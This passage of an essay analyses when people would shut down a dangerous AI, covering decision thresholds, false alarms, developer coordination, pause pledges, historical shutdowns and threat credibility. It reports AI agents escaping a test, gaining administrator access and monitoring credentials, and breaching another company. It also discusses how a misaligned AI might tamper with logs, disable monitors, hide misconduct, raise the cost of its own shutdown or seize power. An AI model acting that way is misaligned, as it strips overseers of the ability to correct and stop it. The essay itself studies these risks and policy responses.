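| Wait a week, then stop if it is dangerous | 12 |
| The same, but q falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the week | 24 |
| The same, but q falls to 0.4 and C rises from 20 to 30 | 27 |

The last two rows show how waiting can go wrong. An AI that copies itself or gets into more systems becomes harder to stop, which lowers q, and C rises if users connect more of their work to it. In the last row, people learn whether the system is dangerous but would still have done better to stop it a week earlier. The table also makes waiting look better than it would be in practice, since it assumes that the test is perfect and that a dangerous system does no damage for a week.

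OpenAI's agents went from controlling one package store to having full administrator access to a research cluster between the alert on 27 June and the one on 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the test. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An AI with such credentials might be able to interfere with the evidence that people are waiting for before they stop it.

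A short pause can be better than either waiting or a full stop. If pausing the system for the week of testing caused a loss of 2, the expected loss would be 14. That is slightly worse than the best case for waiting, but the AI could not gain strength during the pause. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its internal work. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June doubt led to the test continuing.

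OpenAI can follow that rule because pausing an experiment mostly delays its work. A hospital with no fallback could not pause its drug orders every time an alert took more than half an hour to check.

### False alarms

People who follow the threshold rule correctly will still stop many safe systems. If they stop a system as soon as the probability of danger reaches 25%, about three in four of the systems they stop will be safe. At a threshold of 0.05%, almost all of them will be safe.

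Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous systems and 18% of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of five. If ten out of 1,000 systems are dangerous, the monitor flags nine of those and about 178 safe ones, so 95% of its alarms are false. Staff who have seen dozens of false alarms will expect the next one to be false too, and they will usually be right. But each alarm still raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 5%, so they would be wrong to treat it as meaningless.

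Similarly, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training tasks on which a model could cheat, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in training longer, and Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the intrusions. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

A more selective monitor would provide stronger evidence, but it would usually miss more real cases. To reach a ratio of 33 while still catching 90% of dangerous systems, the monitor could flag at most 2.7% of safe ones. AISI revised a cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives, and warned that its results should be read as a minimum because the monitor may still miss some cheating.

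After a public shutdown, it is often impossible to tell whether the alarm was false. If the shutdown prevents a disaster, people see its cost and no disaster, which is also what they see if the system was safe all along. Critics can blame the official who ordered it either way. If people came to think the official was only twice as likely to warn about a dangerous system as a safe one, the next warning would raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 1% to only about 2%. Investigators can limit this loss of trust by studying the stopped model and publishing what they find, which the US government did not do with Fable 5.

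False alarms also do less harm when shutdowns cause little disruption. Office workers put up with fire drills because they are back at their desks in ten minutes. If an AI shutdown closed emergency departments and then proved unnecessary, it might be years before anyone dared to order another.

### If the danger is human extinction

The examples so far treat L as a limited loss. Some researchers think a misaligned AI could kill everyone. If so, the threshold is very low even if a shutdown would be ruinous. Suppose a shutdown would kill eight million people, and the AI might otherwise kill all eight billion. With q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.125%, or one in 800. Counting the loss of future generations as well would lower it further.

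According to this objection, a careful decision-maker would therefore stop the AI almost regardless of C. If people fail to do so, it must be because they don't believe the danger, don't look far enough ahead or can't get political agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025) take a similar view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. They want governments to build the means to halt AI development and use them "if and when there is sufficient political will".

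The arithmetic is correct, and the events at OpenAI support part of the argument. Stopping the hacking test on 27 June would have caused little more than a delay, so even a small chance of danger would have justified it. Staff let the test continue anyway. Since C was low, a failure to see what the evidence meant explains that decision better.

However, p and L have to refer to the same event. If L is extinction, p is the probability that this system will cause extinction, which is much lower than the probability that it will misbehave. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own evidence, including the failure of every attempt to intervene, adapt or recover. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack other companies, but much weaker evidence about the later steps. Suppose there is a 25%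 chance that a system is misaligned, and a one in 10,000 chance that a misaligned system of its kind would wipe out humanity. The probability of extinction is then one in 40,000, well below the threshold of one in 800. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the second one. People who disagree about it can reasonably reach opposite decisions after the same incident.

The objection also depends on q being high. If other developers were about to build equally dangerous systems, shutting down one system might reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, and the threshold would then be 10%. To address this, Barnett and Scher propose an international halt, which would raise q by stopping all such systems together but would also raise C.

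A shutdown might itself carry some risk of extinction, for example if AI systems were helping to contain a pandemic or prevent a nuclear war. L would then appear on both sides of the comparison, so even an enormous L wouldn't automatically favour stopping.

A threshold this low also gives little guidance about when to act. Someone who thinks every frontier model carries a risk above one in 800 should stop them all today, without waiting for an incident. Barnett and Scher would accept something close to that, since they think nobody should build AI that could cause extinction unless there is justified confidence that it will go well. Someone who thinks the risk is far below one in 800 would need very strong evidence before stopping a model, and C would matter a lot to them.

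Even where the objection holds, disbelief and politics depend partly on C. The people a shutdown would hurt have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation of the evidence, as German industry had a reason to believe that it couldn't manage without Russian gas. And a minister who ordered a shutdown at the calculated threshold would be ordering the deaths of eight million people, with a 799 in 800 chance that the AI would never have caused extinction. It is hard to imagine anyone giving that order, even if the arithmetic is right. The same minister might well order a shutdown that would cause only a few weeks of hardship.

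## Who would give the order and who would bear the loss

The threshold rule adds up everyone's gains and losses as if one person felt them all. Whoever gives the order feels only some of them. Suppose that stopping a system would cost the holder of a lever c, and that the holder would lose l if the system were dangerous and kept running. By the same reasoning as before, the holder gains from a stop only if the probability of danger is above:

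c/(q·l)

In the earlier example, C was 20, L was 100 and q was 0.8, so stopping was better for society once the probability of danger passed 25%. Suppose the developer would lose 2 by withdrawing the model and 2 in the disaster. Its threshold is 125%, so it would not gain from withdrawing the model even if it knew the model was dangerous. An official who would lose only 0.1 by ordering the stop and 2 in the disaster has a threshold of about 6%, and might stop systems that society would do better to keep.

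The Commerce Department was in roughly the official's position when it had Fable 5 shut down, while the Pentagon, which relied on Claude, was closer to the developer's. Conscience and fear of lawsuits move both thresholds closer to 25%, but nobody knows by how much.

A developer can also lose money that does not count towards C. When its customers move to a rival, the rival gains the income that the developer loses, so society as a whole may lose very little even though the developer's managers and shareholders will notice the loss.

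Voters make the problem worse for officials, because they can see the losses a shutdown causes but not the harm it prevents. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Stopping an AI because of a warning is more like preparation than relief, so voters may not reward it either.

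### When several people could give the order

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that lawmakers want kill switches for AI, but that it is unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Developers, cloud companies, customers and governments each control some of the means of shutdown.

This division of authority can make a stop more or less likely, depending on what each holder controls. Suppose five holders each have a 30% chance of acting, independently of the others. If any one of them could stop the system alone, the chance of a stop would be 83%. If each controlled only a part and all five had to act, it would be about 0.2%.

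Even in the first case, each holder of an off switch may wait for another to act. Amazon was both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it, so it had good reason to let the government decide about Fable 5.

A bill in Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. This would settle who decides within the United States, but not what happens when developers in several countries have models with the same dangerous flaw. Every developer then has to stop, and each may gain if the others stop first.

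### The coordination problem among three developers

Suppose three developers sell models with such a flaw. Customers will pay 12 in total, which the developers still running share equally. Each running model also causes every developer an expected loss of 3, whether or not that developer has stopped its own. One developer's results are then:

| What the other two do | This developer keeps running | This developer stops |
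|---|---|---|
| Both keep running | −5 | −6 |
| One runs and one stops | 0 | −3 |
| Both stop | 9 | 0 |

This developer does better to keep running whatever the others do. The other two face the same choice, so all three keep running and each ends up with −5, although each would have had 0 if all had stopped. The public, which is not in the table, also faces the danger.

Developers face a different problem if they expect a worse outcome. Suppose one running model is enough to cause a disaster, and the expected loss to each developer is 15 however many models are running. If a rival keeps running its model, a developer has no reason to stop, because stopping would not prevent the disaster. But if both rivals stop, a developer that runs alone gets 12 − 15 = −3, while one that also stops gets 0. Each developer would therefore stop if it were sure the others would too.

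In that case they need a way to check on one another. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, partly so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

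Many people in the industry accept this account of the problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier together. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

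A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has another reason to continue. One reader makes this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds it quickly, and only 60% when someone else does, the careful company lowers the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and at least some of them would be wrong.

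### Promises to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models became dangerously capable before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

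Anthropic (2026) also blamed inconclusive evidence. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the commitment was never firm, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy in April 2025.

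Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Other people had believed the promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors do to him. The old policy was less binding than that comparison suggests, because Ulysses' sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic judged for itself whether it had reached a threshold and could rewrite the policy when it liked.

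### Pauses that developers chose

Developers have slowed down without being required to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its next model, had critical hacking abilities, and paused some of its work (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face breach as another reason for caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Customers were using Astra by 11 September, so the pause did not keep it off the market for long.

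Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

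Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the public gains much less time. The AI progress model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

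Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over its closest rival while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. Anthropic's researchers also kept working during the delay, using the models they already had.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule stayed in force throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

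Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. In the essay Häggström is responding to, Amodei answers this kind of criticism by calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

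It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's rise can have many causes, but it gives no sign that investors punish a company for a short pause.

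### Why withdrawing a product is harder

When a developer delays training, its customers keep the models they have and go on paying for them. People who would have benefited from the next model do not know exactly what they are missing, and few of them will complain. When a developer withdraws a model, people who have arranged their work around it lose it, and the developer immediately loses their fees. When OpenAI ran short of computing power in September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect service for existing subscribers.

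Keeping a finished model from the public is also easier than withdrawing one, although the developer has by then paid for the training. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Staff also fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but they know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies.

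OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model that the public never sees can still become hard to stop if the developer's own researchers rely on it every day. A shutdown would hurt those researchers, who work in the same building as the people who would order it.

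The public can strongly resist the withdrawal of an AI model, as OpenAI learned in August 2025. On the 7th, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model for over a year, from the menu. Some users had built their work around the old model, while others described it as a friend or a partner. They protested so strongly that within about a day Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

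Hardly anyone needed GPT-4o for essential work, and a model that did better on most tests replaced it immediately, so C would have been close to zero if measured by lost output. But OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it gave up little by backing down, and it might have held firm if it had been responding to a serious danger. GPT-4o did raise safety concerns. That April, OpenAI had reversed an update that made it flatter people excessively, and families later sued, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives to kill themselves.

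OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only about 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, which still meant hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not give in. The share was low partly because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying subscribers and gave everyone a newer model by default. Moving people to a replacement first evidently weakens their resistance, but it took OpenAI six months, and there might not be that much time in an emergency.

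### Governments that have paid far more to stop things

The strongest evidence that people would accept a costly AI shutdown comes from the Covid-19 lockdowns. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, shops and workplaces to slow the spread of the virus. By early April, about half the world's population was under orders or official advice to stay at home. The International Labour Organization estimated that people worked about 17% fewer hours between April and June than before the pandemic, a loss equal to nearly 500 million full-time jobs. British output in April was about a quarter lower than in February, a steeper fall than the 10% loss from a complete AI shutdown in the earlier example, in which AI made up 5% of companies' costs and σ was 2.

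The orders caused only part of this. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare neighbouring areas of the United States with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that, because most people were already staying away out of fear.

Japan gave up nuclear power for much longer. Before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan's 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. That May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked a power company to close the Hamaoka plant, which stands where seismologists expected a large earthquake. Kan had no legal power to order this, but the company agreed within three days. Elsewhere, operators shut down reactors one by one for routine inspections and then could not get permission or local consent to restart them. The last one stopped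 in May 2012. Apart from two reactors that ran for a little over a year, Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015, and by the end of 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted.

Japan's government estimated that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen (roughly $36 billion) in 2013. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices also led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Nobody could identify those victims, but the whole country had watched the reactor buildings explode, so the pressure that usually works against a shutdown worked in favour of it.

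The inspections also helped because, once a reactor was off, someone had to take responsibility for restarting it rather than for closing it.

Governments have also cut off the internet in their own countries. Egypt did so for five days in January and February 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The OECD put the direct cost at at least $90 million. India cut off Kashmir's internet in August 2019, restored only slow and restricted mobile service the following January, and withheld fast mobile internet from most of the region until February 2021. Access Now, which campaigns against such shutdowns, counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Iraq, Syria and Algeria have repeatedly cut the internet for a few hours at a time just to stop students from cheating in exams.

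These governments stopped services that people used for work, banking and medical care, and some did so repeatedly. Like the official with the 6% threshold, the officials who gave the orders bore little of the loss. Internet shutdowns are good evidence that governments can impose enormous inconvenience, but weaker evidence that they will do so when the main beneficiary is the public.

### Whether an AI emergency would be similar

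In 2011 and 2020 the harm was easy to see. Officials in 2020 acted partly on forecasts, including one from Imperial College London of up to 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody did anything, but they had also watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up. The harm would also be easy to see if an AI shut down a power grid, but not if it quietly altered records or gained access to more systems. So far, AI incidents have done little visible damage, and Amodei admits that the Hugging Face breach is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

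The public may not need to see deaths first, though. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. But a pause in development would leave them with the AI they already use, so we can't infer much from the poll about whether they would give that up.

Each of these stops also had a clear decision-maker, usually a national government. Kan's success at Hamaoka and Anthropic's compliance with the Commerce Department's letter both suggest that political authority can matter more than legal authority. Frontier AI has such a decision-maker only in the few countries where developers and their data centres are based. A government elsewhere can block access for its own people, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but it can't stop the model.

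People found the closures of 2020 easier to accept because they expected them to be short. Britain's government promised to review its first lockdown after three weeks, but English clothes shops stayed shut for twelve. Japan's reactors were off for inspections. Neither government had to persuade people in advance to accept the full length of the shutdown. An AI shutdown could begin the same way if developers had a known fault to fix, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If every frontier model had a fault that nobody understood, officials could not honestly say when the shutdown would end.

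Fear of losing power could also make rulers more or less willing to shut down AI. A government would probably accept almost any C to stop an AI that was trying to overthrow it. But a government that relied on AI to watch its opponents or run its army might fear the shutdown more than the AI. Mubarak's internet shutdown did not keep him in power, and he resigned nine days after service returned.

Even in 2020, governments kept essential services such as hospitals, food shops and power stations open. Japan replaced its reactors with gas, oil and coal plants, many of which already existed. None of these cases shows that a government would shut down something its hospitals could not work without. In the spring of 2022, Germany kept buying Russian gas because it believed its industry had no substitute.

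Governments also spread the cost of the pandemic closures. Britain spent about £70 billion paying up to 80% of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, so a shop worker who lost her hours did not bear the whole loss. No comparable scheme exists for the customers of an AI company if its system is shut down.

Competition is probably the biggest difference between pandemic closures and an AI shutdown. A government that closed its shops in March 2020 did not expect its neighbours to gain a lasting advantage, and most neighbours closed their own shops within weeks. If the United States shut down all its frontier models, it would have no such assurance about China.

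## Whether a threat to shut down AI would be believed

People can control an AI without ever shutting it down, as long as the AI, or the company that runs it, expects that they would. They then avoid the cost of stopping it, C. But if C is so high that nobody would order a shutdown, the AI or the company may realize this.

### The shutdown game

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to remove a dangerous function from its AI. The developer can comply or refuse. If it refuses, the regulator can shut the AI down or give way. A misaligned AI that received such an order would face the same choice as the developer.

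| What happens | Result for the developer | Result for the public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| The developer defies and the regulator gives way | +1 | −5 |
| The developer defies and the regulator shuts the AI down | −9 | −C |

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. If C is 2, the regulator will order a shutdown, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. The developer can predict this, so it complies and no shutdown happens. If C is 20, the regulator will give way, even though it has the same switch and the same legal powers. The developer can predict this too, so it defies the order and gains 1.

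When C is 20, the developer might still comply because it believes the regulator's threat. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own plan, but the outcome depends on a threat that the regulator would not carry out. According to the economics website Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, a concept that excludes such outcomes. It requires each player's plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, including points that the players don't expect to reach. The regulator's threat fails this test because carrying it out would mean losing 20 to avoid losing 5.

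*The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), first published in 1960, makes the same distinction. Someone who threatens to do what they would want to do anyway only has to tell the other side. But if the act would hurt them too, and they would have no reason to carry it out, they must first change their own incentives.

Announcing a shutdown policy early may not help. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It could say that it will never pay for dams there. But builders know it will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It makes the best decision available at each point and still ends up with houses it didn't want. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer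 the best one to follow once others have acted on their expectations.

Dependence on AI can grow in the same way. A hospital that expects the regulator to give way has less reason to pay for a fallback. Each hospital without a fallback raises C, which makes the regulator more likely to give way.

### How likely a shutdown has to be

A threat can work even if the other side doubts it. Let G be what the developer gains from defiance if it gets away with it, D what it loses if the regulator shuts its AI down, and r the chance that defiance leads to a shutdown. On average, defiance then brings the developer:

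(1 − r)G − rD

This is above zero only if:

r < G/(G + D)

In the example, G is 1 and D is 9, so defiance is worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is below 10%. A developer that thought the regulator would give way 85% of the time should still comply. Schelling derives the same condition, with the gain set to 1.

However, the regulator has to notice defiance before it can punish the offender. If it would notice 30% of the time, and order a shutdown in 30% of those cases, r is only 9% and defiance is worth the risk. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some reluctance to act, and vice versa.

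### Ways to make the threat believable

Most of Schelling's solutions require people to give up some of their freedom to back down. For example, some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock, so there is no point in threatening the driver. An automatic trigger could similarly shut down an AI without anyone needing the courage to give the order, for instance whenever a monitor detects the AI copying itself to another company's servers.

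A trigger can also cause false alarms. Schelling compares it to a watchdog, which may be readier to bite people walking past if it is readier to bite burglars. Suppose C, the public's loss from a shutdown, is 20, and a trigger shuts down a defiant AI 20% of the time and an obedient one 2% of the time. The developer then loses 1 on average by defying and only 0.18 by complying, so it complies. The public loses 0.4 on average from false alarms (2% of 20), much less than the 5 it would lose if the regulator gave way. But if dependence on AI raised C to 300, the public would lose 6 on average from false alarms and would be better off without the trigger.

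A more aggressive trigger would start to do more harm than good at a lower value of C. If it always stopped a defiant AI but also stopped an obedient one 10% of the time, this would happen once C passed 50. Schelling concludes that when a threat can go off by accident, the best one is only slightly stronger than it needs to be. A weaker threat also does less damage if the other side misunderstands it and defies it anyway.

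People might also keep the power to override the trigger, especially after a few false alarms. A developer that knows this can defy the order and then argue for an override.

Another method is to hand the decision to someone else. Schelling suggests an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat, and who has no responsibility for the damage. A safety agency whose only duty is to enforce shutdown rules would come close to this. It might also be too eager to order a shutdown, since its officials would bear little of C. The government that set up the agency could also overrule it as soon as emergency departments started closing. The threat is more believable if overruling the agency takes a vote in parliament than if a minister can do it alone.

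A regulator could instead build a reputation by carrying out its threats early on, even at a loss. Selten tested this idea in a 1978 article about a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain would lose less by sharing the market than by starting a price war, but a price war might frighten off rivals in the remaining towns. In the last town, no rivals remain to frighten off, so the chain will share. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

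Selten called this a paradox because he thought that in practice the chain would fight and the rivals would stay away. Trockel (1986) notes that the formal analysis of Selten's game does not confirm that expectation. But in 1982 two pairs of economists, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a reputation for fighting can deter rivals if they suspect even slightly that the chain prefers to fight.

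The US government gained some reputation of this kind by forcing Fable 5 offline, but only for ordering shutdowns that cost little.

Threats are also easier to believe when they are divided into small steps. In Schelling's example, a country that receives foreign aid may not believe that the donor would end all aid over some misused money, because that would hurt both countries. But it will believe that the donor would make a small cut for each small misuse. A regulator could similarly slow an AI down or remove one function before stopping it. If the developer loses only 1 from the first step instead of 9, the chance of punishment has to exceed 50% to deter the developer. The regulator can probably make punishment that likely, since the step does the public little harm.

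The developer can use small steps too. If each violation is too minor to justify a response, the regulator may never find a good moment to act. A misaligned AI might also treat the first small restriction as a warning and prepare for the next.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling thinks that saying one might act usually fails to keep an opponent guessing, because it admits that the person making the threat is still free to choose. If carrying out the threat would hurt that person, the opponent can guess that they won't do it. A threat is easier to believe when the outcome isn't fully under the person's control. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize a rowing boat and drown everyone, but if he starts rocking it, the others have to take the risk seriously.

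Control over AI already has some of this uncertainty. A government might be unwilling to shut down an AI that hospitals need, but in a crisis a judge could order a shutdown, a cloud company could cut off the servers, or frightened staff could unplug them. If five people could each stop the AI on their own, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of a shutdown would be almost 10%, which is about enough to deter the developer in the example.

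The drawback is that the danger has to be real. People who rock a boat to make a threat believable may capsize it, and letting an AI crisis get out of control could likewise lead to a shutdown that nobody wanted. A lucky escape doesn't show that the risk was small. Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

### An AI that can estimate human reluctance

People can try to bluff by pretending that the cost of shutdown is low, but it is hard to fool an AI that runs the affected systems. An AI that schedules a hospital's operations knows whether the hospital still has its old software, and it may be able to read the emergency plans and the director's emails. It could also raise the cost of shutdown, for example by recommending that the hospital drop its fallback to save money.

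An AI would still find some government decisions hard to predict. Schelling points out that a government's decision in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, which studies they have finished and who argues most forcefully. The people involved don't know in advance what they will do, so even an AI that had read all their emails might be unable to predict it. This uncertainty helps people, because a modest chance of shutdown can be enough to deter the AI.

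A modest chance of shutdown would not deter an AI that had much more to gain. With D still at 9, an AI that expected to gain 1,000 by taking control of a country would go ahead unless the chance of shutdown was above 99%. The threat of shutdown is therefore better at deterring small violations than attempts to take over. It would also be less effective against an AI that didn't mind being shut down, perhaps because copies of it would keep running elsewhere. If D were only 0.5 and G were 1, the chance of shutdown would have to exceed 67% to deter the AI.

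Even if an AI believes the threat, it may hide its misconduct rather than stop. Schelling advises attaching threats to acts that people can see, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one. People could likewise threaten to shut an AI down for tampering with its logs or switching off a monitor, without waiting for proof of harm, so that trying to hide misconduct would itself risk shutdown.

The calculation assumes that the AI weighs gains against losses consistently. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in were less consistent, since some joined in while others refused. A threat probably would not have affected them all in the same way.

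### A company that expects regulators to give way

A company has known owners, bank accounts and executives who can go to prison, so it is easier to threaten than a misaligned AI. A company may also obey an order it could have fought, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

But a company can make itself harder to punish. Schelling borrows the term "coercive deficiency" for a government department that deliberately spends its annual budget too early, so that the legislature has to give it more. An AI company could do something similar, even unintentionally, by offering a low price to hospitals that hand over all their record-keeping. Governments have rescued many banks that they had hoped to let fail, which gives a large AI company some reason to expect the same.

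A regulator can avoid part of the problem by choosing a punishment, such as a fine or a ban on signing up new customers, that could hurt the company with almost no harm to the public. The regulator would then have little reason to back down, so the company would believe the threat. These penalties work only while there is time to change the company's behaviour, because neither penalty stops an AI that is already doing harm.

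Kydland and Prescott's example suggests another answer. Their government could pass a law against building on the flood plain instead of promising not to protect houses built there. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on dependence, such as a rule that hospitals must keep a working fallback. The regulator would have to enforce the rule early, while breaking it was still a minor offence and C was low.

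### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States could also threaten to stop one another's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In their proposal, a state that tries to gain total dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting the AI's training. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

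A government's threat to attack a rival's AI is in one way easier to believe than a threat to shut down its own, because the attack mostly destroys something that another country depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a government could not tolerate backing down, because a rival with a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. They think this standoff already exists by default, though states would have to work to keep it stable.

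One weakness is that the attacker has to count retaliation as part of the cost. To show how far fear of a rival can go, the paper mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both rivals built large nuclear arsenals. The paper's other example, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. States are apparently more willing to carry out secret sabotage than open attacks, and sabotage may only delay a rival.

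Secrecy also makes sabotage a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a state that blames a failed run on faulty chips learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and will probably try again. Schelling writes that the effect of a punishment must be easy to see. Secret sabotage can still slow a project down, but the saboteur has to let the other side find out about it to deter the next project.

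It is also hard to decide how much AI progress should trigger an attack. Moving missiles to a new base is a visible act, but a company can move towards superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which clearly calls for an attack. States may act too late if they set the threshold too high, while a threshold that is too low could let a false alarm lead to an attack on a country that was doing nothing unusual.

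A state could also hit the wrong target, because the same data centre may train a new model and run the AI that hospitals use. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to allow inspections, so that states can tell a dangerous project from an everyday service. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Joint off switches would let several states stop a project together. These measures would make the threat safer and easier to believe, but they require countries that are threatening each other to cooperate a good deal.

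In the paper, the standoff is meant to give states time to agree on ways of checking one another's projects, and it is not expected to last for decades.

### When an AI has reason to act first

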